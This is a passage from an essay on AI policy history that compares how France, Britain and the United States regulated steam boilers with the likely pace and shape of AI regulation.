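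Which model fits boiler regulation depends on the country. Fressoz explains in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* that France regulated steam boilers in 1823, before any had caused an accident there. The government had heard of explosions in Britain and America, and wealthy Parisians were complaining about the machines next door, so it asked the Academy of Sciences for a standard. By 1828 the rules set a boiler's minimum thickness based on its diameter and working pressure. The expert-networks model therefore fits both the timing and the content of the French rules.

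Britain knew about the danger earlier but rejected a steamboat safety bill in 1817 and did not regulate factory boilers until 1902. Fressoz attributes much of the difference to the number of machines already in use. France had about 200 steam engines in the early 1820s, while Britain had thousands of boilers whose owners would have had to replace or alter them. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, except that France could learn from other countries' accidents while change was still cheap.

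The policy windows model probably still ranks first on these cases, partly because it is so flexible. The expert networks model moves up on timing because of France and down on content because of genetically modified crops. The ranking below first place therefore depends heavily on the choice of cases.

### What four cases cannot show

Four cases are too few to show how likely a law is after a disaster, or how long one takes on average. At least one country eventually adopted binding rules for each of the four technologies, so the set leaves out technologies that governments never regulated. The cases also come only from democracies. The scores are judgements made with knowledge of the outcomes, and another person could reasonably score several of them differently.

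The dates of laws are also a poor guide to safety. In the 1880s, British insurers covered about half of the country's 100,000 or so boilers and inspected them regularly, without a national standard. Britain waited so long for one partly because it chose a different method. America got a federal law in 1838, but it did not make boilers noticeably safer.

### How AI differs

AI changes faster than any of the four technologies did. Langlois and colleagues note that the western steamboat engine had reached its mature form by the end of the 1830s, so a rule proposed in 1840 still made sense in 1852. Few technical rules for AI would stay useful for twelve years. Fast change should bring a first rule sooner, because new products and incidents keep drawing legislators' attention back to AI. But a rule that works should take longer, since the technology may have changed by the time officials understand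 what was wrong with the first rule.

The small number of leading developers should shorten the delay. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the most general models need large amounts of data and computing power, which limits who can build them. A government can call six companies to a meeting, as the White House did in 2026, but it could not have gathered every steamboat owner on the Mississippi. Large companies can also lobby more effectively than scattered owners, so this advantage shrinks if they resist. It would also shrink if many more developers could build equally capable models cheaply.

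A broad law will probably take longer to pass for a technology with many uses. Boilers killed people mainly by exploding, and Congress could write a test for that danger. AI affects medicine, hiring, schools and weapons, which different committees and agencies oversee. Divided oversight was a problem even for aviation in the 1920s, when existing congressional committees refused to give up their parts of the subject to a new one. Narrow rules could come sooner, as Italy's privacy order against ChatGPT did.

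Rivalry between states should further delay rules that slow a country's own companies, but speed up export controls and other rules aimed at a competitor. France was an exception in the 1820s. It was trying to catch up with Britain, and officials hoped that scientific standards would make French machines safer and also better than British ones. Rivalry might also lead a government to regulate AI sooner if it saw safety rules as a way to make its AI more trusted and easier to sell.
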